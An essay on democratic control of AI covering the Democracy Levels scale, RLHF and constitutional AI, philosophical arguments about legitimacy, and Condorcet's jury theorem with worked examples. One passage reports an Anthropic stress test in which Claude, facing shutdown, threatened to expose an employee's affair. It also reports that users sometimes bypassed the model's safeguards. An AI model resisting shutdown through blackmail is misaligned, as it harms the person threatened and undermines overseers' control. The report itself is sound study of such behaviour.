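# Should Democratic Consensus Constrain AI Decisions in High-Stakes Settings?

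## What would be constrained, by whom, and how firmly

Democratic control of artificial intelligence is the idea that people affected by AI systems should have a say in how companies and governments build and use them, whether by voting, by deliberating or through elected representatives. It is part of an old dispute in political philosophy about whether the many should be able to overrule a knowledgeable few. It matters most for high-stakes decisions, where an error would deprive people of their lives, liberty, livelihoods or political control and might be irreversible.

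Anderson Cooper raised the dispute with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, in a CBS *60 Minutes* segment that Paramount+ dates 16 November 2025. Cooper told him that "nobody has voted on this", according to a column in Townhall, a conservative American outlet. Amodei agreed, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the decisions. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Amodei still held this view in September 2026, when he told Cooper in a CNN interview that the technology "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

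Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, argues in the Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, that the public should get a vote on these systems because no referendum approved them. He admits that he has no idea what question would be on the ballot. That is a gap in the proposal, because voters could be asked at least four quite different questions.

### Four decisions under one slogan

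"Democratic AI" is an ambiguous phrase. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues point out that people in the industry often use "democratization" to mean wide access, but cheap access to a chatbot doesn't give anyone a say over it. Demos Helsinki's *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (2026) aims to distinguish the term's competing meanings at different stages of an AI system's life.

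Voters could decide whether anyone should build or release a given system at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) puts this decision before every technical step, since the people affected may reject any use of AI for some purposes. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety when the *60 Minutes* segment aired, so the companies largely policed themselves. One decision voters could face is whether to pause development. Amodei told Good Morning America in June 2026 that a pause would work only if every relevant developer agreed to it, including those in adversary countries, and only if others could verify it. Even a unanimous American vote would therefore bind only some of the developers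 whose conduct matters, and no electorate includes everyone affected.

The rules a system follows once it exists are a separate matter, and Anthropic and the US government have fought over them in public. The company sought to draw "red lines" around the government's use of its model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. In CBS News' *Full interview*, Amodei called the move retaliatory and said the company was standing up for American values. It is not clear which side was the democratic one. Hegseth serves an elected president, but a presidential election doesn't show what voters think about a particular red line. Amodei claimed to be defending values that voters hold, though he does not answer to them.

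Some decisions concern a single case, such as a benefit claim, a military target or a transplant. Suppose a hospital's software ranks two patients for one donor liver and puts the younger first. The public can reasonably decide how much age should count, but a public vote on these two patients would not be sensible and would appal most people. In cases like this, collective judgement has to take the form of a general rule made beforehand, with a court or an appeal body to check that the hospital followed it.

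The last question is whether an AI should govern. A city council might, for example, let an AI system set the budget and give up its own power to reverse the result. This would be a handover, a voluntary transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems. It differs from the other three decisions because people who give up this authority may also lose the usual remedy for a bad decision, which is to remove whoever made it. The hardest dispute in the subject is whether better decisions could ever justify that loss.

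A person can give different answers to these questions without contradiction. For example, they might want the public to vote on the rules for allocating donor livers but not on individual patients, and also want a flat ban on handover to AI.

### Who speaks for the public

Collective judgement also takes several forms, and they can give opposite answers from the same opinions.

Under majority rule, 151 of 300 voters are enough to decide. A supermajority rule requires more, commonly two thirds, so 200 must agree and 101 can block. Suppose 180 of the 300 want to forbid the release of a model and 120 want to allow it. If forbidding release takes two thirds, the developer can release the model, but if permitting release takes two thirds, the developer cannot, even though the votes are the same. Anyone who proposes a supermajority rule for AI is therefore also proposing a default for when the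 threshold isn't met, and ought to say which one.

A citizens' assembly replaces the mass vote with a small group of ordinary people chosen by lot. In the version that Ovadya and colleagues describe, the organisers start with a remit (the question and the limits on the answer) and the population the decision concerns. A representative sample of that population studies the question and returns a decision. An outside organisation with experience of such events usually runs the process. Assemblies are attractive for AI because they can work at any scale, even globally, where no electoral roll exists. But almost everyone affected has to accept the judgement of people they did not choose.

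Elected legislatures are slower, but they can pass laws that bind everyone in a country, and voters can vote their members out. By Rogelberg's count, all fifty American states had introduced AI bills and 38 had adopted measures on transparency or safety, in the absence of federal rules. AI companies take an interest in who writes such laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political committee that favours AI safety regulation and opposes committees backed by OpenAI's investors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who warned about AI-run cyberattacks of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would serve them and drive out open-source competitors. Whether or not he was right about the motive, a legislature is a less independent check on AI developers when they help pay for its members' election campaigns.

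Courts differ from the others on this list because judges apply what an earlier legislature enacted, not what the public wants today. A judge may rule for a benefit claimant whom a current majority would turn away. The ruling still rests on collective judgement, made in advance and in general terms, which is probably the only workable kind for single cases.

### From advice to binding rule

In a consultation, the public gives advice that the decision-maker is free to ignore, so people can have their say without changing anything. Agenda-setting lets people choose which questions come up and which options are on offer. A veto lets them block a proposal but not write a better one. A binding rule settles the matter, and the decision-maker has to follow it. Only vetoes and binding rules are constraints in the strict sense, meaning limits that nobody in charge may override.

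Ovadya and colleagues turn this into a scale, the Democracy Levels, modeled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The scale starts with a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide without anyone's approval. Each level moves another part of that power to a democratic process. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
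|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, on a question and at a time of the company's choosing | The public makes recommendations and the company turns them into rules as it sees fit |
| L2 | Specifies a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance | The public writes the rules and the company applies them, barring such a veto |
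| L3 | Binds the company, within the remit and where the decision is feasible | The company must apply the rules as written |
| L4 | Begins automatically, with binding results, when an agreed condition occurs | The plan to deploy a new model sets off a new round |
| L5 | Decides when and how democratic processes take place, under checks and balances | The public system also controls when to reopen the rules |

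On this scale, the company, not the public, holds the veto at L2. A public veto would presumably count as an L3 process limited to yes-or-no decisions. At L3, the company still chooses whether to put a decision to the public. It could bind itself to the public's view on how its chatbot tells jokes and never consult the public on a release decision. The company gives up control of the agenda only at L4, so the step from L3 to L4 is larger than it looks.

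The feasibility exception at L3 also deserves suspicion, because the company's own engineers are best placed to call a rule unworkable. The framework requires a procedure for settling this beforehand. Bachmann and colleagues see a related danger that technical arguments will override public input on how much weight each affected group should get. They would also give that question to a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers.

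Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project at L1. A roughly representative sample of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause in training a model that it released. The project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting principles in advance, and a binding promise to adopt the result could have taken it to L3.

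Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's moderation decisions. Its rulings on individual posts regularly bind Meta, so they are at L4, while its opinions on general policy are advisory, so they are at L1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI do aim to be representative, but they only inform the company, so they are also at L1. A level measures how much power has been transferred and is little help in judging whether the recipient deserves it.

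For this reason the framework pairs the levels with thirteen qualities of the process and its surroundings, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the public accepts the result. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with a deficient process can lock in a bad decision. They also sensibly allow different levels for different matters. For example, a company might keep release decisions at L2 and put its model's rules at L4, or accept a binding decision for only two years. This means the more democratic option may not be the safer one, and the framework leaves open which decisions belong at which level.

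### How values get into a model

Public control over a model's rules is only as effective as the methods used to make the model follow them. A large language model first learns to predict text, so it can produce either polite or cruel answers. Developers then shape its behavior, mainly by two methods.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, human raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to predict the raters' choices. In the standard version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

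The values a model learns depend on the raters, on whoever recruits and instructs them, and on how training combines their preferences. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer a blunt answer to some moral question and 40 prefer a guarded one. The reward model gives the blunt answer a modest lead of about 0.4 points, but training to maximise that score can push the language model towards bluntness nearly every time, so that the minority's preference has little effect. Developers usually soften this effect by penalising large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Bachmann and colleagues treat the handling of such disagreement as a collective decision that somebody is already making, usually without calling it one.

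The other method begins with a model constitution, a written set of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. In constitutional AI, a technique introduced by Anthropic, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then does much of the raters' work by judging which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements train the reward model. A constitution is well suited to democratic input because people can read it, object to a clause and vote on an amendment, which they cannot do with a hundred thousand comparisons by anonymous raters. Several developers have run trials in which members of the public contributed principles.

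Neither method guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic teaches Claude ethics, but CBS News reported that malicious users had sometimes bypassed its safeguards. In one of the company's stress tests, Claude, running as an email assistant at a fictional firm, responded to an impending shutdown by threatening to expose an employee's affair. Anthropic says that it made changes and that the behaviour did not recur on retesting. So a vote can bind a developer to use a certain text, but getting the model to follow that text remains an engineering problem.

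### Deciding well and deciding rightfully

There are two kinds of argument for letting the public constrain any of this. The first is that collective judgement tends to produce better decisions, because many people together know more than a few do and their errors may cancel out. Philosophers use the term "epistemic democracy" for the view that this at least partly justifies democracy. The opposing position is epistocracy, rule by those with the most knowledge or competence. An engineer who says that only people who understand a model should set its limits is making an epistocratic argument.

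The other group of arguments concerns legitimacy, which is what makes it rightful for someone to decide for others, whether or not they decide well. Ovadya and colleagues list three common justifications for democracy. Two of them concern legitimacy: that democracy legitimises the use of power, and that it shares power in a way that respects people's moral equality and prevents domination. The third is that democracy leads to better decisions.

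The Townhall column accepts one family of arguments and rejects the other. It argues that voters are often wrong and that a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing, but that democracy provides consent and a way to remove those in power when they fail. On this view, AI executives don't need to be elected because they answer to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. The market is a weak check, however, when the people affected aren't customers. Someone whom a bank's software turns down for a loan can't cancel a subscription, as a dissatisfied chatbot user can. Ovadya and colleagues agree that users should make most choices about AI for themselves. They see a stronger moral case for collective decisions where AI burdens or benefits third parties, where those people cannot reasonably opt out, and where the effects are large enough to justify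 the expense of a democratic process. The column reserves for democracy the question of who holds power and how far it reaches. If control of advanced AI is a form of power, that principle covers much of what the column would leave to the market.

Different evidence bears on each family. The claim about better decisions can be tested wherever there is an independent way to tell good decisions from bad ones. Theorems can show under what conditions a group will outperform its members, and experiments can show whether real groups meet those conditions. The records of democracies and autocracies, and of majorities that went badly wrong, show what happens outside the laboratory. Such evidence could in principle favour the experts, or a machine.

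Evidence that an AI makes better decisions could not by itself settle who has the right to decide. A neighbour who would manage your money better than you do has no right to take over your bank account. Legitimacy depends on different facts: whether the people affected had a part in making the rule, can challenge a decision and get it reversed, and can remove the people who made it.

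## The philosophical argument: who has the right to decide for others

Suppose an AI company hires the wisest moral philosophers alive and trains its model to follow their advice, and the advice happens to be correct. Many democratic theorists would still deny that the company has any right to impose that advice on everyone who depends on the model. They argue that thoughtful people disagree about euthanasia, eating meat and what the rich owe the poor, and nobody can prove their view to the rest. Anyone who builds one of these views into a widely used AI system therefore needs a justification other than "it's true". The justification these theorists propose is that the people affected had a say in the decision.

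This argument doesn't depend on whether voters choose well, so it appeals even to people who doubt that they do. But its defenders have to explain what is wrong with being ruled well by someone you didn't choose.

### Why knowing better doesn't make you the boss

According to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher David Estlund divides the usual case for expert rule into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know more of those answers than others, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the inference from knowledge to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients choose to follow a doctor's advice, but most people never consented to the government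 that rules them, so a ruler's authority needs some other basis.

Estlund thinks the right to decide for others comes partly from being acceptable to them. As Christopher Jay summarises the view, political authority has to be acceptable to the people subject to it, and rule by the wise fails that condition even if it would produce better decisions. Writing in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this to the idea of giving economists extra votes. Even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, for instance because they suspect that highly educated people share unnoticed biases. For Estlund, the possibility of reasonable doubt is enough to defeat the economists' claim to extra votes.

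According to *Authority and Expertise*, it makes sense to obey an expert only if you can identify one more reliably than you could answer the question yourself. In a divided society, most citizens either can't do that or would have reason to follow different experts, so no single expert gains authority over everyone. By the same reasoning, it doesn't make sense to obey an AI system if you can't tell whether its moral judgement is good.

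Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, replies that nobody has to claim that expertise gives them the right to rule. Econlib (2011), an economics blog, describes his argument that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. On this view, ignorance disqualifies people from ruling others, which is different from saying that knowledge qualifies them. But this only moves the dispute to who should write the test of competence, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

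Mulligan has a more damaging objection. If any reasonable doubt is enough to defeat a form of government, democracy fails too, because a reasonable person can doubt that majorities should rule. Estlund's defenders can answer that people can accept an equal vote without accepting that their neighbours are wiser than they are. That is true, but the answer assumes that ranking citizens needs a special defence and treating them equally doesn't. Mulligan seems right that acceptability alone can't select democracy, so the argument also needs a commitment to equality.

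Estlund's point still allows experts to govern. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy is a kind of expert rule, since elections can select unusually competent people and give them considerable freedom to govern. They think this version escapes the usual objections to epistocracy. By the same reasoning, the public could appoint specialists to write an AI system's rules, provided it could also dismiss them. A company's specialists may be just as competent, but the public didn't appoint them and can't dismiss them.

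### Two arguments from equality

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, and that when they disagree about justice, an equal say is the way to show it. He starts from the fact that people's interests conflict and that everyone's judgement about a fair settlement is fallible. People also tend, often without noticing, to favour arrangements that suit their own interests and upbringing. If one group decides for everybody, the others have good reason to suspect that their interests came second, however sincere the group was.

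A pastor in Lagos can read the rules that a San Francisco company wrote for its model, and she may like most of them. But she can't tell whether the company gave her interests the same weight as its own, and she has grounds to complain about that even if it did.

Christiano's argument also limits what a majority may do. A majority that took away a minority's vote or basic liberties would be denying the equality that gives its own decisions authority. He also worries about minorities who lose every vote, because an equal say means little to people who never get their way.

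Niko Kolodny, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the complaint is about social hierarchy. A servant with a kind and sensible master may get everything he wants, but he is still subordinate to someone who could decide otherwise and over whom he has no comparable power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people have a claim against this kind of inferiority. On his view, a benevolent dictator is objectionable even when his decrees are excellent, because a state has enormous power over its residents and avoids making some of them subordinate to others only if they all have an equal opportunity to influence what it does.

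With AI, the hierarchy that concerns Kolodny would be between people. A small team at a developer can change what millions of users are able to do with a model, and those users have no similar power over the team. Kolodny allows that some hierarchies are tolerable. A manager's power over an employee, for example, is less troubling if it ends at five o'clock and the employee can easily quit. He calls such conditions "tempering factors", and they matter a great deal for AI.

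### Can a refusal to buy meat be coercion?

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence work out what the argument requires to apply to AI. They separate the choice of a system's rules from the engineering that makes the system follow them. RLHF and constitutional AI are part of the engineering, and neither is democratic in itself, since a company can base either one on the judgments of philosophers or of the public.

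Steingrüber and Baum think that if somebody could prove a rule was correct, the proof would justify imposing it. (Estlund would also require the rule to be acceptable.) But people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, whether such questions have a single right answer, and how anyone would find it. This uncertainty leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a "justificatory gap", which democrats hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say.

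What needs justifying, on their analysis, is mostly coercion and not authority. A teacher has authority over pupils because her instructions give them reasons to act. A police officer can simply stop people from doing what they want. AI systems more often resemble the police officer. A self-driving car with a speed limit built into it doesn't order the passenger to slow down. It just drives slower. To show that democracy is needed to prevent illegitimate coercion of this kind, its supporters have to establish four things:

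1. The choice of an AI system's rules can coerce the people who use it.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process would justify it.
4. Rule by experts could not make it legitimate or prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum illustrate the problem with a personal assistant that won't let its user buy meat because its rules forbid it. If this is coercion, whoever wrote the rule is responsible, not the software. An abusive partner can similarly coerce someone by limiting what they can do with their bank account.

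Whether the rule is coercive depends on what else the user can do. If she can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a butcher, the rule doesn't coerce her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers or a bowling club's dress code coerces its members. If shops took orders only through that assistant, she would have great trouble buying meat, and the rule would be coercive. Steingrüber and Baum compare these background conditions to Kolodny's tempering factors.

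This is a serious objection to the democratic argument as people often make it. A chatbot that declines to write a joke hasn't coerced anyone if a dozen others will write it. But a choice between models helps only if they differ on the rule in question. If ten assistants all refuse to buy meat, switching between them doesn't help the customer, which is why Steingrüber and Baum warn about systems with uniform values as well as about monopolies. Switching also has to be practical. A worker whose employer runs everything through one assistant can switch only by changing jobs. And only users can switch, so the option doesn't help people like the rejected loan applicant.

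Even where the coercion is real, calling it wrong is awkward, because the argument began with uncertainty about values and now relies on the claim that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. Steingrüber and Baum describe this as a tension, not a contradiction. A person can be unsure about euthanasia and still be fairly sure that coercing people requires a good reason. That seems a sufficient answer, though it means accepting that the argument rests on some moral views.

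### A sum that experts could do

Experts might have a justification that doesn't require proving any moral theory. Steingrüber and Baum take it from *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), in which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Choiceworthiness is how good or bad an option is according to a given moral theory. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is correct, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

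Suppose a panel of experts is deciding whether the assistant should buy the meat. They give an 80 per cent probability to the view that eating meat is fine and a 20 per cent probability to the view that it is gravely wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Probability | Buy the meat | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is fine | 80% | +10 | 0 |
| Eating meat is gravely wrong | 20% | −100 | 0 |
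| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | 0 |

The rule recommends refusal, although the panel thinks the purchase is four times as likely to be harmless as harmful. With these scores, the rule gives the same result for anyone who thinks the animal-welfare view has more than a one-in-eleven chance of being right. The experts can tell an angry customer that they haven't imposed their favourite theory on her, because they gave her view most of the weight and the result was still refusal.

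She should ask where the −100 came from. If the purchase scored −30 on the animal-welfare view, the total would be 8 − 6 = 2 and the assistant should buy the meat. The answer changes once that score falls below −40. There is no agreed way to compare a customer's enjoyment on one theory with an animal's suffering on another, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice is as contestable as the original question. The method also allows an improbable theory to determine the result if its scores are extreme enough. A view with a 1 per cent chance of being right would outweigh all the others here if the purchase scored −10,000 on it.

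Steingrüber and Baum note that democrats must either criticise the rule itself or show that it gives the wrong kind of justification. Estlund's argument suggests how to show the latter. The rule may be excellent advice for someone deciding what to cook for herself, but it doesn't settle who may decide what other people eat. An expert who handles uncertainty well still has to justify having authority over others.

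### What a fair process would add

Advocates of democracy have to show that their own method does better. The most developed proposal for AI comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Keeling develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

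Gabriel and Keeling reject two popular views of what an AI system should aim at, that it should do what people intend and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. A landlord who uses an assistant to screen tenants may have clear intentions, and the assistant may serve them honestly, but the applicants have claims too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a similar set of parties: the user, the developer, society and the system itself. Gabriel and Keeling would weigh the parties' claims using principles produced by a fair process. In their view, the principles are right for the system to follow because of that process, not because they are true.

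*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a closely related standard from contractualist ethics, which requires rules to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard is demanding, and it protects individuals better than a headcount would, because a thousand landlords' mild annoyance wouldn't automatically outweigh one family's homelessness.

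But someone has to decide what counts as a fair process. Any recognisably democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone. People who reject those assumptions have no reason to accept the result, and a vote on the voting rules would raise the same question again. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. I don't think democrats can solve it from a neutral position, and they shouldn't try.

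Disagreement alone doesn't lead to democracy, so supporters of democratic constraints on AI can appeal to the equality that Christiano and Kolodny defend. They can argue that people who disagree should decide democratically because each is owed an equal say. They can also point out that every alternative needs a defence, including the present arrangement in which companies decide.

The other worry is that a process open to everyone may produce very few rules. Nearly everybody agrees that an assistant shouldn't help to poison a neighbour, but people disagree about euthanasia and about many less contentious questions. Steingrüber and Baum call the norms that people do share the "lowest common normative denominator". If developers add further rules to make the system usable, they again impose values that some people reject.

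Some evidence suggests that agreement goes further than this. Google DeepMind (2020) points to human rights, which have wide international support and can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested a way of reaching agreement in five studies with 2,508 participants. Some participants chose a principle for an AI system behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in the group. They were more likely than participants who knew their position to choose a principle that put the worst-off first, and more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. These results are encouraging for questions about who gets what, but they help less with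 eating meat or euthanasia, where people disagree even when they have nothing personal to gain.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose training AI systems to follow legal rules that legitimate institutions have already made, such as those on fraud or discrimination. Legislatures pass such rules without unanimity, so they can be much more detailed than a universal consensus could be. Kolt and colleagues present law as a minimum, and they acknowledge that deciding which country's law applies is difficult.

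A majority vote does not require everyone to agree. The people who lose are still coerced, but in return they get an equal part in the decision and a chance to reverse it. Whether that is enough depends on how much they lose and how often. For at least some uses, Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture in which the public and experts both contribute judgements, and institutions prevent any one set of values from becoming unavoidable.

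### One public model or many

The writer Andy Masley thinks the search for collectively chosen values is a mistake. His *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* distinguishes two ideals. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over their government without letting them crush one another. Homogenizing democracy looks for the majority's values and imposes them on everyone. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If the town votes on every new building, the Muslims probably won't get a mosque.

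A vote on a model's values could go the same way. Masley says that more Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, and that a model with the median American's views would be unsure about evolution. He would prefer communities with radically different outlooks to have their own powerful models, none claiming to represent everybody. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, similarly object to calling a system democratic just because a majority prefers its policies. Democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and deliberation, during which people can change their minds.

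Masley's case is strong against a single model with majority-approved opinions, but much weaker against democratic constraints in general. He doesn't intend to reject all such constraints, since he wants the public to have a say over dangerous weapons and concentrated power. The mosque is safe only if the town can't override a rule protecting it, and somebody has to make that rule. Many models would likewise need common limits, such as a ban on helping to make nerve agents. They would also need a market that small communities can enter, but *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) points out that training large language models takes so much computing power that it favours a few dominant firms.

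Masley admits he likes current models being more liberal than the public. That is an argument from results, which a creationist has no reason to accept. He also says he would reconsider whose values should count, even the Taliban's, if AI determined almost everything that happens. His position therefore depends on people being able to use something else.

### Where nobody can leave

A defendant can't choose another court because she dislikes its software, a family on benefits can't take its claim to a rival welfare office, and a pedestrian can't opt out of police facial recognition. The objection that users can switch doesn't apply in these cases, and the state can enforce the result. Gabriel argues elsewhere that AI systems in settings governed by norms of justice must meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to the worst-off.

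Bogiatzis-Gibbons calls his minimum standard for government AI systems "weak" democratic control. Citizens must know that a system exists and what it can do, its use must follow valid laws made under fair elections, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise it. Elections alone aren't enough because, if both parties in a two-party system support unlawful surveillance of a minority, members of that minority can vote freely and still have no real choice. His "strong" form extends democratic control to private AI and to the question of whether a field such as child protection should use AI at all.

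The public can control decisions without voting on every case. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, take unelected officials as their model. People generally have good reason to accept a public health official's decisions because democratic institutions oversee the official and the official can give reasons that people can challenge. An AI system that denies a benefit should have to meet the same conditions, because a claimant who gets a score without an explanation has no reasons to challenge on appeal.

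A democratic mandate may still not be enough. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some people facing life-altering decisions have a right to a human decision-maker, even if an AI system would reach the same conclusion. On this view, someone sentenced to life in prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence means for a human life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka would leave the boundaries of this right to public deliberation. But if the right exists, a legislature that voted to automate all sentencing would wrong defendants even if the vote was fair.

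Weapons are the most extreme case. The target of an autonomous weapon can't leave, can't appeal or reverse the decision afterwards, and usually has no vote in the country that launched it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that states are very unlikely to give voting rights to non-citizens. Voters at home can stop their government from using such a weapon, or hold it responsible for using one, but their vote can't give the target an equal say. Any justification owed to the target has to come from rules that also protect foreigners, such as the laws of war.

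## What theorems show about group decisions

The claim that democracy makes better decisions depends on voters choosing well, but the arguments from equality don't. Theorems can show how well voters would have to choose, and how independently of one another, for a majority to outperform a single well-informed adviser, but they can't establish how well real voters choose.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

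The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known result in 1785. He considered a group voting between two options, one of which is correct, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. He assumed that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Adding voters then makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

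For an odd number of voters *n*, the formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* voters. If three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 16.6 per cent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8 per cent. The majority therefore has a 57.5 per cent chance of being right. Larger groups do much better if each voter is right more than 50 per cent of the time.

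| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 11 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| 101 | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is wrong less than once in a thousand votes. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong, and it would be better to follow one voter chosen at random. The theorem therefore supports majority rule only on questions where voters do better than chance, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

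### When everyone reads the same misleading report

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Even when a secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, their errors can have a common source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several such sources, including testimony every juror heard, concepts every juror learned and a noisy courtroom. If a convincing witness is lying, the jurors will tend to make the same mistake.

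Suppose a safety report reaches every voter before a vote on whether a company may release an AI system. The report has a 60 per cent chance of being sound and a 40 per cent chance of being misleading. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time if it is sound, but only 45 per cent of the time if it is misleading. Overall, a lone voter is right 54 per cent of the time. A group of 101 is right about 65 per cent of the time, but a group of 1,001 only about 60 per cent, and adding more voters doesn't help.

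This happens because the majority of a very large crowd almost always agrees with the report, even when it is misleading, so the crowd is only as reliable as the report. Smaller groups do slightly better because their majority is sometimes right by luck when the report is misleading. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time is more reliable than any such crowd, whatever its size.

The theorem still does not apply if we hold the shared evidence fixed and assume that only the remaining errors are independent, because the evidence will sometimes be misleading, and most voters are then probably wrong. In 2013, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more realistic theorem that allows for such cases. It requires that voters be at least as likely to beat 50 per cent accuracy by any given margin as to fall short by the same margin. Larger groups are then more reliable, up to a ceiling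 set by how often the evidence points the right way. The safety report example breaks this condition because voters are sometimes 45 per cent accurate and never 55 per cent accurate, which is why the group's accuracy can fall as more voters join.

Improving the report should come before trying to raise turnout. If the report were sound 90 per cent of the time, a large crowd would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than the adviser.

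Shared error is a particular problem when voters consult the same AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose the leader is a chatbot, and voters who think for themselves are right 55 per cent of the time. If one voter in ten copies the chatbot and the chatbot is wrong, the share of correct votes will be about 0.9 × 55, or 49.5 per cent. A large electorate will then choose the wrong answer, even though nine voters in ten ignored the chatbot. If the chatbot is usually right, the group may be more accurate overall than it would be without it, but it can no longer correct the chatbot's mistakes.

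Discussion has a similar drawback, because people who share evidence are exposed to the same flaws in it. It can still be worthwhile if it makes each person more accurate, and the encyclopedia conjectures that it usually does. Experiments on groups have tested this.

### How much should a very accurate voter count?

Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally competent. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time joins a panel with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time, so the panel does worse than the expert alone. Choosing members by lot, as a citizens' assembly does, avoids part of this problem. The members of a larger assembly are then no less competent on average than those of a smaller one, whereas a panel that picks the best candidates first must add weaker ones as it grows.

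If the organisers know how accurate each member is, they can do better than either a simple majority or the expert alone. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that, when errors are independent and neither option is more likely to be correct at the outset, the most accurate rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, and chooses the option with the greater total weight.

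| Accuracy | Weight | Equivalent number of 55% voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 7 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 11 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 23 |
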